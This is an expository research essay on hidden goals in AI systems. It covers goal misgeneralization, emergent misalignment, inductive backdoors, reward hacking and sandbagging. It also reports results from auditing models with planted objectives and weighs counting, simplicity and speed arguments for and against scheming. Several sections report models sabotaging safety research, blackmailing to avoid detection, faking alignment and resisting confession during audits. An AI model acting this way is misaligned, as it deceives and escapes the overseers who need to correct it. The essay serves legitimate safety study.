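Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that went for the coin and one that just went right earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal the designers did not intend.

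Counting how often the agent got the coin would have been a poor way to find this out. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in an agent's path.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it about half the time in those levels, it loses only about 1% of the total reward. That small difference was enough to change which goal training favoured. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar improvement from spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, after which the agent went to coins anywhere. A small difference in reward is not always enough, though. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied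 the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large, even though doing so no longer earned the full reward.

In another maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the inductive bias of the network and its training determined which one the agent followed.

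Finding out which goal the agent learned requires moving the coin. The results were consistent across seeds, so training a second agent would have revealed nothing. Retraining would likewise not have revealed the skin-lesion network's reliance on ink.

Langosco and colleagues also found two different goals in one training run. Their agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In training, the level ended at a wall next to the coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

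Calling this a goal is a claim about behaviour. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' calculation to test that claim on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading competently to the wrong place came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The result doesn't show that the networks search internally for ways to reach a goal.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

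In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers in the original experiment at 20%, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

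All the training examples were code. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful fits them as well as one that is malicious everywhere. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why fine-tuning produces the malicious model. They found that the narrow and broad solutions correspond to different directions in the network's inner layers, and that the broad one is easier to reach and more stable. If it is also flatter, the bias towards solutions that fill more of weight space may favour the worse behaviour here.

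Betley and colleagues had included a control with the same insecure answers, but in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on these data passed the usual tests, so an innocent explanation for the code seemed to have prevented the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training seven times with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with or without the note. The effect depends on the model, since the rate was only 0.3% with GPT-4o.

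### Triggers that nobody planted

Diluting bad training data with good data may not remove the bad behavior in every context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. Training on the harmless recipes penalizes the model for being malicious everywhere, but it doesn't determine how far the exception for fish extends. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, even though that question had nothing to do with recipes.

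Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a stronger version of the same result. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. When it was told to write its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25.0%. When GPT-4o was instead fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, the rate under the same instruction was only 0.41%, but this was still above the original model's rate of zero.

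A backdoor is a trigger that switches on hidden behaviour, and normally somebody puts it there. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data and the model infers both. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt said the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model took on the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

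In the same work, Betley and colleagues trained a model on a mix of about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless questions and answers. The 90 answers, all in an unusual format, gave details that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model identified as ChatGPT in normal use, but took on Hitler's persona when a prompt asked for that format.

Dubiński and colleagues used these data to test a proposed remedy. They trained GPT-4.1 ten times, changing only the seed, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to explain away the odd answers. They then asked each model its name in the unusual format. When the question came without an added instruction, four of the ten never answered "Hitler" and three did so at most 1% of the time, compared with an average of 31% for models trained without the remedy. With the training instruction,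 the nine models on which the remedy had worked answered "Hitler" almost every time. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of them never gave that answer and others gave it 90% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a hidden persona that varies with the seed. The runs had the same data and settings but may not have reached the same loss, so the comparison is less tidy than McCoy and colleagues' comparison of BERT copies with matched accuracy. But a developer who tested without the added instructions would have had no reason to prefer a model at 0% to one at 90%.

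### The same cheating under different descriptions

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. They then changed only the training prompt, adding a sentence that described hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but their other misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

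Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* with the openly available Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They scored misalignment using simulated conversations and two staged scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail somebody to stop the installation of a system that would detect misalignment, and in the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to hack under a neutral prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. Models that learned to hack under the permissive prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

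Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model beforehand that hacking is fine. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permissive prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the model described hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. Afterwards, its misalignment scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Runs with and without the documents both ended up hacking almost 100% of the time, so more hacking does not explain the difference. The documents alone had raised misalignment on the blackmail test, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that test.

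The model's stated belief was therefore a poor guide to what it would learn next. Documents could influence later learning when they created a new link. For example, models trained on documents describing reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny suspect that pre-training had already linked hacking to villainy too strongly for their documents to undo.

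It is unclear how much the permissive prompt actually removes. Another group repeated the experiment on different models and found no measurable benefit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a similar method, adding a sentence to the prompt only during training. Two small models exploited a loophole almost every time with the sentence and almost never without it, so a test that left the sentence out would have missed the exploit. Similarly, when MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to remove misalignment with ordinary safety training on conversations, it disappeared from tests that looked like conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

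### Correct answers that fit two rules

These models learned from rewards or from bad examples. A Bayesian predictor would do neither, so a fairer comparison is an experiment in which every training answer is right. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. The label "Reward: 5" always appeared next to the correct option and "Reward: 0" next to the others, so a model could answer every training question correctly by solving it or by following the label.

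Without the labels, the models still averaged between 72% and 78%. When Jia and Wu moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained without labels. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word worked just as well. Telling two of the models to ignore the label made almost no difference.

The outcome depended on whether the two rules ever conflicted during training. Jia and Wu used a set of science questions to compare a label that was always right with one that was right half the time.

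| Label in training | Accuracy without labels | Wrong options chosen when labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Right half the time | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| Always right | 86.0% | 94.6% |

Jia and Wu say that following a label doesn't by itself show an internalized goal, and they found no broader misalignment in these models. The experiment is still a useful model of the problem for predictors, because we can work out what a Bayesian would answer. Both rules fit all the training data, so the data don't change their relative odds from the prior. A Bayesian who thought the rules equally likely beforehand would split the probability equally between the correct option and the mislabelled one. One of the trained models scored the mislabelled option higher by an average of 18.9 on a natural-log scale, or odds of about 160 million to one.

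Training towards the posterior would penalise that certainty if it sampled queries with a misplaced label. The plan for the Scientist AI also leaves out rewards for the effects of its answers and doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, both of which probably contributed to the other results. These experiments therefore show that when two goals or rules earn nearly the same score, something other than the score determines which one the model learns, and sometimes it is the same one in every run. They don't show that a Bayesian predictor would acquire a goal.

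### Searching for planted objectives

If developers can't tell a model's goal from its scores, they have to look for it in other ways. Researchers test how well this works by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors who don't know it to find it. In a 2025 test by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the planted objective, which was a tendency to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers.

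Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that play the same game and can talk to the model, inspect its inner layers and search its training data. The inspection tools and the data search were key to winning. A single agent often fixated on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents helped. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the results may overstate how well they work.

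Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One model slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An auditing agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. The most successful tool made the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. Tools for looking inside the network did worse. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received extra training that penalised confessions. On those models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

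Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried a version of Anthropic's release audit on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one saboteur. The auditor found incriminating evidence against the other two by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal anything. Even so, the auditor missed some evidence, including one model's description of its plan to sabotage Anthropic, which it produced when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed".

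| Audit | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one agent | Chat, inner layers, training data | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, many agents pooled | The same | 42% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all models | Chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all models | Chat and the best tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | Average over all tools | 22.2% of attempts |
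| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | Test conversations | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent and human | Test conversations | 3 of 3 saboteurs |

With success rates like these, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, one as hard to find as those in the hardest models. If an audit with a 22.2% chance of finding such a goal, and no false alarms, finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to 0.0778 / (0.0778 + 0.9), or about 8%.

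False alarms are a problem too, because real models have many odd habits that nobody planted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore included harmless decoys among models that had learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that underperformed.

Audits also work best on models whose answers reveal their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined medical models with planted biases concerning race, age or gender. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditing agent with chat access found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A predictor that returns only probabilities would give an auditor much less to examine.

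Further training can reveal differences between models that conversation does not. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious dangers, that appeared only when the prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks drew out the habit equally rarely from both models in a pair. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 450 blatant examples of the habit, changing only 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit learned from these examples faster.

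Fine-tuning separated the earlier networks A and B in the same way. The proportion of weights updated matters, because updating too few changes nothing and updating too many lets both models learn the habit equally well.

The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only a large search had found prompts that trigger this. Fine-tuning 10% of the weights distinguished this behavior from lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had looked for and not found. When only 5% of the weights were fine-tuned, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviors reached 0%.

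Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. To use it, an auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need examples that roughly match the behaviour it causes. If a predictor slants its answers to help one company, the auditor would have to think of testing for favouritism, and probably for favouritism towards that company.

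## Arguing from inductive bias that hidden goals are unlikely

Audits can miss hidden goals, and a nearly perfect score doesn't rule them out. One can still argue that training rarely produces networks with hidden goals, even if such networks fit the data equally well. Researchers have argued for and against this based on the number of possible goals, how much a goal adds to a network's description, and how much computation it uses.

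### Theories and networks have different priors

People in this debate use "prior" for two things. The theory prior gives probabilities to explanations of the world. The designers of the Scientist AI would write it down, and it would favour short explanations. The network bias is the inductive bias of the training procedure, which nobody writes down and engineers learn about mostly by experiment.

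The theory prior can be sound when the network is not, and vice versa. Suppose the posterior probability that an action causes harm is 0.5, but the network outputs 0.01 because the action would help a certain company. The theory prior may still be flawless, because it only helps determine the posterior, which this network fails to match. Now suppose a network matches the posterior exactly, but the posterior gives most of its weight to a theory in which some agent controls the data for its own ends. The network's answers then serve that agent, even though the network has no goal of its own.

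### Counting goals

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares well-behaved networks to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the Bible to learn what God wants, and Blaise Pascal obeys to avoid possible punishment. Only one set of values matches God's exactly, and there are several ways to study the Bible, but a person who obeys for Pascal's reason could care about anything. A network could likewise score well because it has the intended goal, because it aims at whatever its developers want, or because good scores keep it in use until it can pursue a different goal. Hubinger calls the last case deceptive alignment.

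Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "schemer" for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers runs roughly as follows:

- A non-schemer that scores well must have the intended goal, or one that closely tracks it or the training score.
- A schemer that scores well can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happy people.
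- So more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers.
- So, other things being equal, training will probably return a schemer.

The last step treats every high-scoring system as equally likely, which Carlsmith doubts. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose Mexican. Training could also overcome a much larger imbalance. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent halved the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. Nobody knows whether steps narrow the possibilities this way, so the example shows only that the ratio alone doesn't determine which kind of goal training produces.

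Carlsmith therefore argues more loosely that, because so many goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training avoids it. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its own training, and was trained by ordinary methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, estimate the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They object that counting arguments for scheming would also prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples, and almost all of them get nearly all the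 remaining sums wrong. A function chosen at random from these would almost certainly fail on new sums, but real networks get them right.

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which treats outcomes as equally likely when we know of no reason to favour any of them. They also think goals are the wrong things to count, because a goal is a summary of behaviour, not a separate part that training fills in at random. Even an explicit internal objective may describe a system badly. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. More searching would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, but it wouldn't make the program blackmail the hospital's managers.

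The best reply came from commenters on the essay, who pointed out that training produces a setting of the weights, and many settings can produce the same function. Mingard and colleagues showed, by drawing weights at random, that more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Counting settings instead of functions therefore favours simple functions, which is consistent with networks generalizing. This count can still favour unwanted goals if there are enough of them.

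Another commenter objected that the argument now depends entirely on the weighting and not at all on the counting. Almost every possible value for a coin's bias is wrong, but someone who has seen 600 heads in 1,000 tosses can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The commenter also noted that moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agents' goal, although countless stranger rules would have fitted those levels too.

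*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry, to show why the choice of what to count matters. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord by picking two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick a random midpoint.

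A commenter on that post proposed counting something specific, all the weight settings of one enormous transformer, and expected friendly systems to be a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones. The author replied with an analogy from biology. Most DNA sequences that would make an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs. The author still accepts that a count is some evidence, but thinks it is weaker the less it resembles real training.

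These counts compare goals with one another, and Carlsmith's estimate assumes a goal-directed system. For a predictor, the dispute is over whether training on Bayesian answers produces a goal at all. A relevant count would take accurate predictors with equal loss and compare the volume of weight space occupied by those with a hidden goal to the volume occupied by those without one. If planting a goal shrank a predictor's volume, as poisoning did for Scherlis and Belrose's image network, that would be some evidence against the counting argument.

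### How much a goal adds to a network

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* also makes the case in terms of simplicity. Hubinger treats a network as a world model, a planning procedure and an objective. Networks that do well on a demanding task all need much the same world model and planning procedure, so only their objectives differ in how long they take to describe. "Act on human values" may need a long description, while "get as many gold coins as possible, for ever" needs a short one. As developers make the intended objective more complicated, a network that has it must take longer to describe, but a schemer need not.

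Carlsmith answers that the saving is tiny. If 1% of a trillion-weight network holds 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or one millionth of the network. The schemer saves less than that, because it also needs the concept of honesty to do well in training. It saves only on the link between its planning and that concept. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average, so at one weight per bit the saving is about 50 weights in a trillion.

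Whether 50 weights is a small saving depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because spare weights can lower the loss, 50 of them are negligible. But if training favours simple networks even when they perform no better, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a given network, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith distinguishes these two possibilities and finds the first more convincing.

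The simplicity argument for schemers is weaker for predictors. It relies on replacing a long objective with a short one, and a predictor's objective may already be short. Carlsmith cites a view, which Hubinger shares, that minimizing the error in predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. A network that just calculates probabilities might need no objective at all, in which case a goal would be an addition and simplicity would favour the network without it.

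Belrose and Pope add that other biases of neural networks count against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This second bias is evidently not a great obstacle, since Betley and colleagues' model took on a murderous persona when a prompt gave the year as 1984. A hidden goal in a guardrail might also require only a low answer on a few rare queries, rather than a dramatic change in behaviour.

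Researchers could test Hubinger's version by training networks on a series of tasks with increasingly complicated intended objectives and seeing whether unintended goals become more common. Carlsmith points out that if training favoured simplicity very strongly and the training path didn't matter, schemers should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, even one unrelated to their training. For example, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up maximizing hydrogen. Langosco and colleagues' agents instead pursued things that had accompanied reward in training, such as the right-hand end of the level. Those agents weren't schemers, but the result makes the strongest form of the simplicity argument less plausible.

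### How much an agenda adds to a theory

Bengio and colleagues use simplicity in another place, in the theory prior. They want to show that the posterior will give little weight to theories with hidden agendas, and they reason as follows:

- Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability.
- Putting an agent with an agenda into a theory takes extra bits.
- The addition is likely to make the theory's predictions worse.
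- So theories with hidden agendas get little posterior weight.

Ten extra bits divide the prior probability by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten.

As with networks, however, the number of possible agendas also matters. If each of the 1,024 possible values of ten bits described a different agenda, the theories with agendas would together have as much prior probability as the theory without one. But most of those values presumably don't describe a coherent agenda.

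Data can also outweigh a fixed penalty. Suppose the longer theory predicts each of a million observations better by 0.00001 nats. The total advantage is 10 nats, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000, far more than the penalty of 1,024. This is the right result if the data come from people who have hidden agendas, because a system that predicts fraud needs theories that contain fraudsters. So the argument excludes only agendas that don't help explain the data.

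The number of extra bits also depends on the language in which designers write the theories. Sterkenburg and colleagues stressed the same dependence for the simplicity of models. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes a similar point about the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computer programs that could produce the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Being free to choose the language could help with the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the world by variables that each have only a few direct causes. In such a language, adding an agent that meddles with many variables would require changing the description of each one.

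Researchers could check the argument by sampling theories from a trained world model. Theories with hidden agendas should be rare if the data came from a source without deceivers, and should become more common when the researchers add deceivers to the data. If they were common even without deceivers, the penalty would be too weak. A good result still wouldn't show whether the network that answers the queries has a goal, because the 10-bit penalty doesn't apply to networks.

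### Agents that come free with simple laws

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that a theory can contain agents without using any bits to describe them. Mark Xu explains the idea in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can describe a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve there. They could work out that the behaviour of their universe affects the predictions of anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior. They could keep their program among the likely explanations by producing outputs that match somebody's data so far, and then change the outputs when an important decision depends on them.

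An ordinary theory of the same data also has to describe the laws of our universe and pick out the one camera that recorded the data. Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits and the camera 300, for a total of 1,300. A theory based on the other universe might need 1,000 bits for that universe's laws, 200 for an output that its inhabitants control, and 50 for their decision to imitate this camera. At 1,250 bits, it would be about 10¹⁵ times as probable as the ordinary theory. If the output took 300 bits instead, the ordinary theory would be more probable by the same factor. The argument therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

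In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano defends the claim that such an output would take few bits to specify. A single camera on Earth is a very arbitrary place from which to read data. A civilization that wanted to send a signal could use something much easier to pick out, such as the highest-energy events in its universe. It could also limit the effort it puts into trying. If its members decide to act with a probability of 1%, that adds only about 7 bits.

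A critic in the same discussion objects that the inhabitants can't know which events their universe's program turns into output. In the critic's example, the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, so there are 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible rules. Guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, as many as writing the rule directly into a program, and intelligence doesn't help because the inhabitants have no clues. Christiano replies that they can ignore the rules they can't influence and prepare for many of the others at once.

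Another difficulty, raised in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no computer program can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Beings inside a program therefore can't either, and it is unclear how they would search for the people who use it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) accepts that Christiano's argument suggests deception even in the limit of perfect prediction. But it notes that this limit is uncomputable, and that approximations a real computer could run might be completely fine.

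If Christiano is right, a unique optimum would offer no protection, because a network could match the posterior on every query and the posterior itself would still serve somebody's plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a version of this problem that doesn't require another universe. A predictor might conclude that its data come from a simulation run by a future malign AI to influence its predictions. It might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the simulated world. The proposed remedy is to make the predictor treat its cameras as particular physical devices, not as one of many possible streams of data.

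Developers can't directly test the argument about other universes, but they could monitor the version about simulations by repeatedly asking the predictor, as they increase its computing power, how likely it is that somebody is simulating its data. A rising probability would support the worry, and one that stayed near zero would be some evidence against it.

### The cost of computation

The speed argument is the main inductive-bias argument against schemers:

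- A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer.
- Pursuing a hidden goal takes some of it, for example to check whether the time has come to act.
- That leaves less computation for prediction and raises the loss.
- Training lowers the loss, so it tends to return networks without hidden goals.

Carlsmith illustrates a schemer's extra computation with a network that performs 10,000 steps for each input. If deciding to play along in training takes ten steps, a schemer uses 0.1% of its computation on something other than the task. A schemer's simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights, according to the estimate for the concept of honesty. Carlsmith concludes that the speed disadvantage is probably larger than the simplicity advantage, but that both could be too small to affect training.

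By a rough calculation, the computation a schemer uses for scheming could raise its loss very little. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2 nats, proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. Losing 0.1% of the computation then raises the loss by 0.0001 nats. Changing only the seed gave the final losses of Kim and colleagues' models a standard deviation eighty times as large. But if training behaved like a draw from the posterior over weights, the same 0.0001 nats over ten trillion examples would add up to a billion nats, and training would almost never produce the schemer. The strength of the speed argument therefore depends on how closely training resembles such a draw.

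A hidden goal may also take no computation away from prediction. Hubinger observes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a network's size usually sets a fixed limit on its computation, and the network gets no reward for using less. If some of the network's capacity is idle, a hidden goal can use it without making any prediction worse.

Developers could make computation scarcer, for instance by choosing the smallest network that fits the data. Hubinger expects this to work badly. In some experiments, error on new examples peaks at about the size where a network can just fit its training data, and falls again for larger networks. The smallest network that fits would then generalize worst. Carlsmith notes Rohin Shah's objection that today's language models don't fit all their training data, so this peak may have little relevance to them. Carlsmith also suggests milder measures, such as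 tighter time limits or requiring a system to do its planning in notes that people can read.

Another reply to the speed argument is that planning helps with prediction. A network may have to search through possible moves to forecast a chess player's next move, and plan as a company's managers would to forecast its strategy. If training builds a general planner for these purposes, the network needs only a little extra computation to use it for a hidden goal.

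Using a planner to model other people is still different from using it to change the world. When the training data are fixed in advance, choosing an answer for its effect on the world can't improve the loss. An imperfect planner would sometimes choose such an answer during training, and gradient descent would then weaken whatever caused it. A planner that could reliably recognize training would avoid this correction, but so would a network that crashed outside training. Avoiding correction therefore doesn't explain why training would produce the planner in particular.

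Researchers could measure these effects by planting the same hidden goal in networks of several sizes and then continuing ordinary training. If the speed argument is right, the goal should raise the loss, and training should remove the goal faster in smaller networks, which have less computation to spare. If the goal survived at every size without measurably raising the loss, the argument would be weak.

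Bengio and colleagues also apply the speed argument to theories, and in doing so they mix the two priors. They say that a theory with an agent in it would "incur a double penalty", because it is longer and because it predicts less well. Their support for the second claim is that the network has too little computing power to plan a takeover without making its other answers worse. But the planning in that example happens in the network, while the length penalty applies to a theory. A network whose goal appears in none of its theories would be penalized only for the extra computation.

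Limited computing power is a good reply to Christiano. A trained network can't simulate a universe until civilizations appear in it, so it would badly estimate the predictions of a theory that requires such a simulation, and would give that theory little weight. But this protection weakens as computing power grows, and the Scientist AI's main guarantee concerns the limit of unlimited computing power. Designers could keep the protection in that limit by making the prior over theories penalize running time.

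### What would have to replace uniqueness

An argument from inductive bias can substitute for uniqueness only if it gives a probability that training returns a predictor with a harmful hidden goal. It must start from a measure over networks, which is a rule for how much each set of networks counts. Bertrand's paradox shows that the choice of measure can change the answer, so the argument must also include a reason why its measure is relevant to training. The distribution of starting weights is a natural candidate because engineers know it exactly, and a prior over theories can't replace it.

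The argument then needs an upper bound on the share of networks with similarly low loss that have any harmful goal, including goals nobody has thought of. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* expresses the problem in bits. If training is 1,024 times as likely to return a deceptive network as a good one, developers are 10 bits short, and a modest change such as using ensembles might be enough. If they are 10,000 bits short, they may need a fundamentally different kind of training. Hubinger doesn't know which is closer. To keep the chance of a harmful goal below one in a million, the odds would have to favour good networks by about 20 bits.

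Finally, there must be evidence that training produces networks with the probabilities the measure assigns, or at least doesn't produce bad networks much more often. Repeated training can't establish very low rates directly, because even with a perfect test for hidden goals, it would take about three million runs without a hidden goal to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Researchers would instead have to compare predicted and observed rates in small networks, where bad outcomes are common enough to count, and check whether the agreement holds as the networks grow. The bound that Bengio and colleagues propose for dangerous predictors has this form.

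## Testing a proposed bound on dangerous predictors

The 2026 paper on the Scientist AI makes the fullest attempt at this kind of argument. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under the distribution of networks at random initialization, dangerous networks are rare among those with similar loss. They assume that training can change this only so much. Unlike their limit result, the bound covers every step of training.

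Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the accepted amount, A, compared with withholding every answer. The definition concerns only effects, so a hidden goal and an ordinary mistake can both make a predictor dangerous. They apply it to harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an escape from human oversight, and leave aside harms that a few unrelated mistakes could cause.

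### The theorem and a small example

Divide the range of possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width. A loss band is the set of predictors whose loss falls in one of these intervals. The theorem uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share of any band, at any step.

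The probability that a run has a dangerous predictor at step t is then at most C_bad × R_shell. To prove this, write P₀ for probabilities at initialization and Pₜ for probabilities after t steps, and add up over all bands B:

Pₜ(dangerous) = Σ Pₜ(B) × Pₜ(dangerous | B)

≤ Σ Pₜ(B) × C_bad × P₀(dangerous | B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ Pₜ(B) = C_bad × R_shell.

The second line follows from the definition of C_bad and the third from the definition of R_shell. The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

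Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the limit on enrichment is granted. They formally require only that C_bad be finite, which doesn't guarantee a useful bound. If R_shell is one in a billion, a C_bad of 1,000 gives a useful bound of one in a million, but a C_bad of a billion gives a bound of 1. The choice of A matters too, because a stricter limit on risk makes more predictors count as dangerous and can raise R_shell.

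In the two-weight example, suppose a predictor is dangerous if its answer to (1, −1), which is w1 − w2, is 3 or more in either direction. The starting weights come from the normal distribution used before. The loss depends only on w1 + w2, which carries no information about w1 − w2, so 3.4% of the predictors in every band are dangerous at the start. Gradient descent never changes w1 − w2, so C_bad is 1 and the bound of 3.4% equals the actual share of dangerous predictors after training.

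With an optimizer that changes only w1 instead of gradient descent, each run ends at w1 = 2 − w2, and the resulting predictor outputs 2 − 2 × w2 for the query (1, −1). This output is at least 3 or at most −3 whenever w2 starts below −0.5 or above 2.5, which happens in 31% of runs. Training makes dangerous predictors about nine times as common, although neither the data nor the loss contains any information about that query.

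### Training without a signal about consequences

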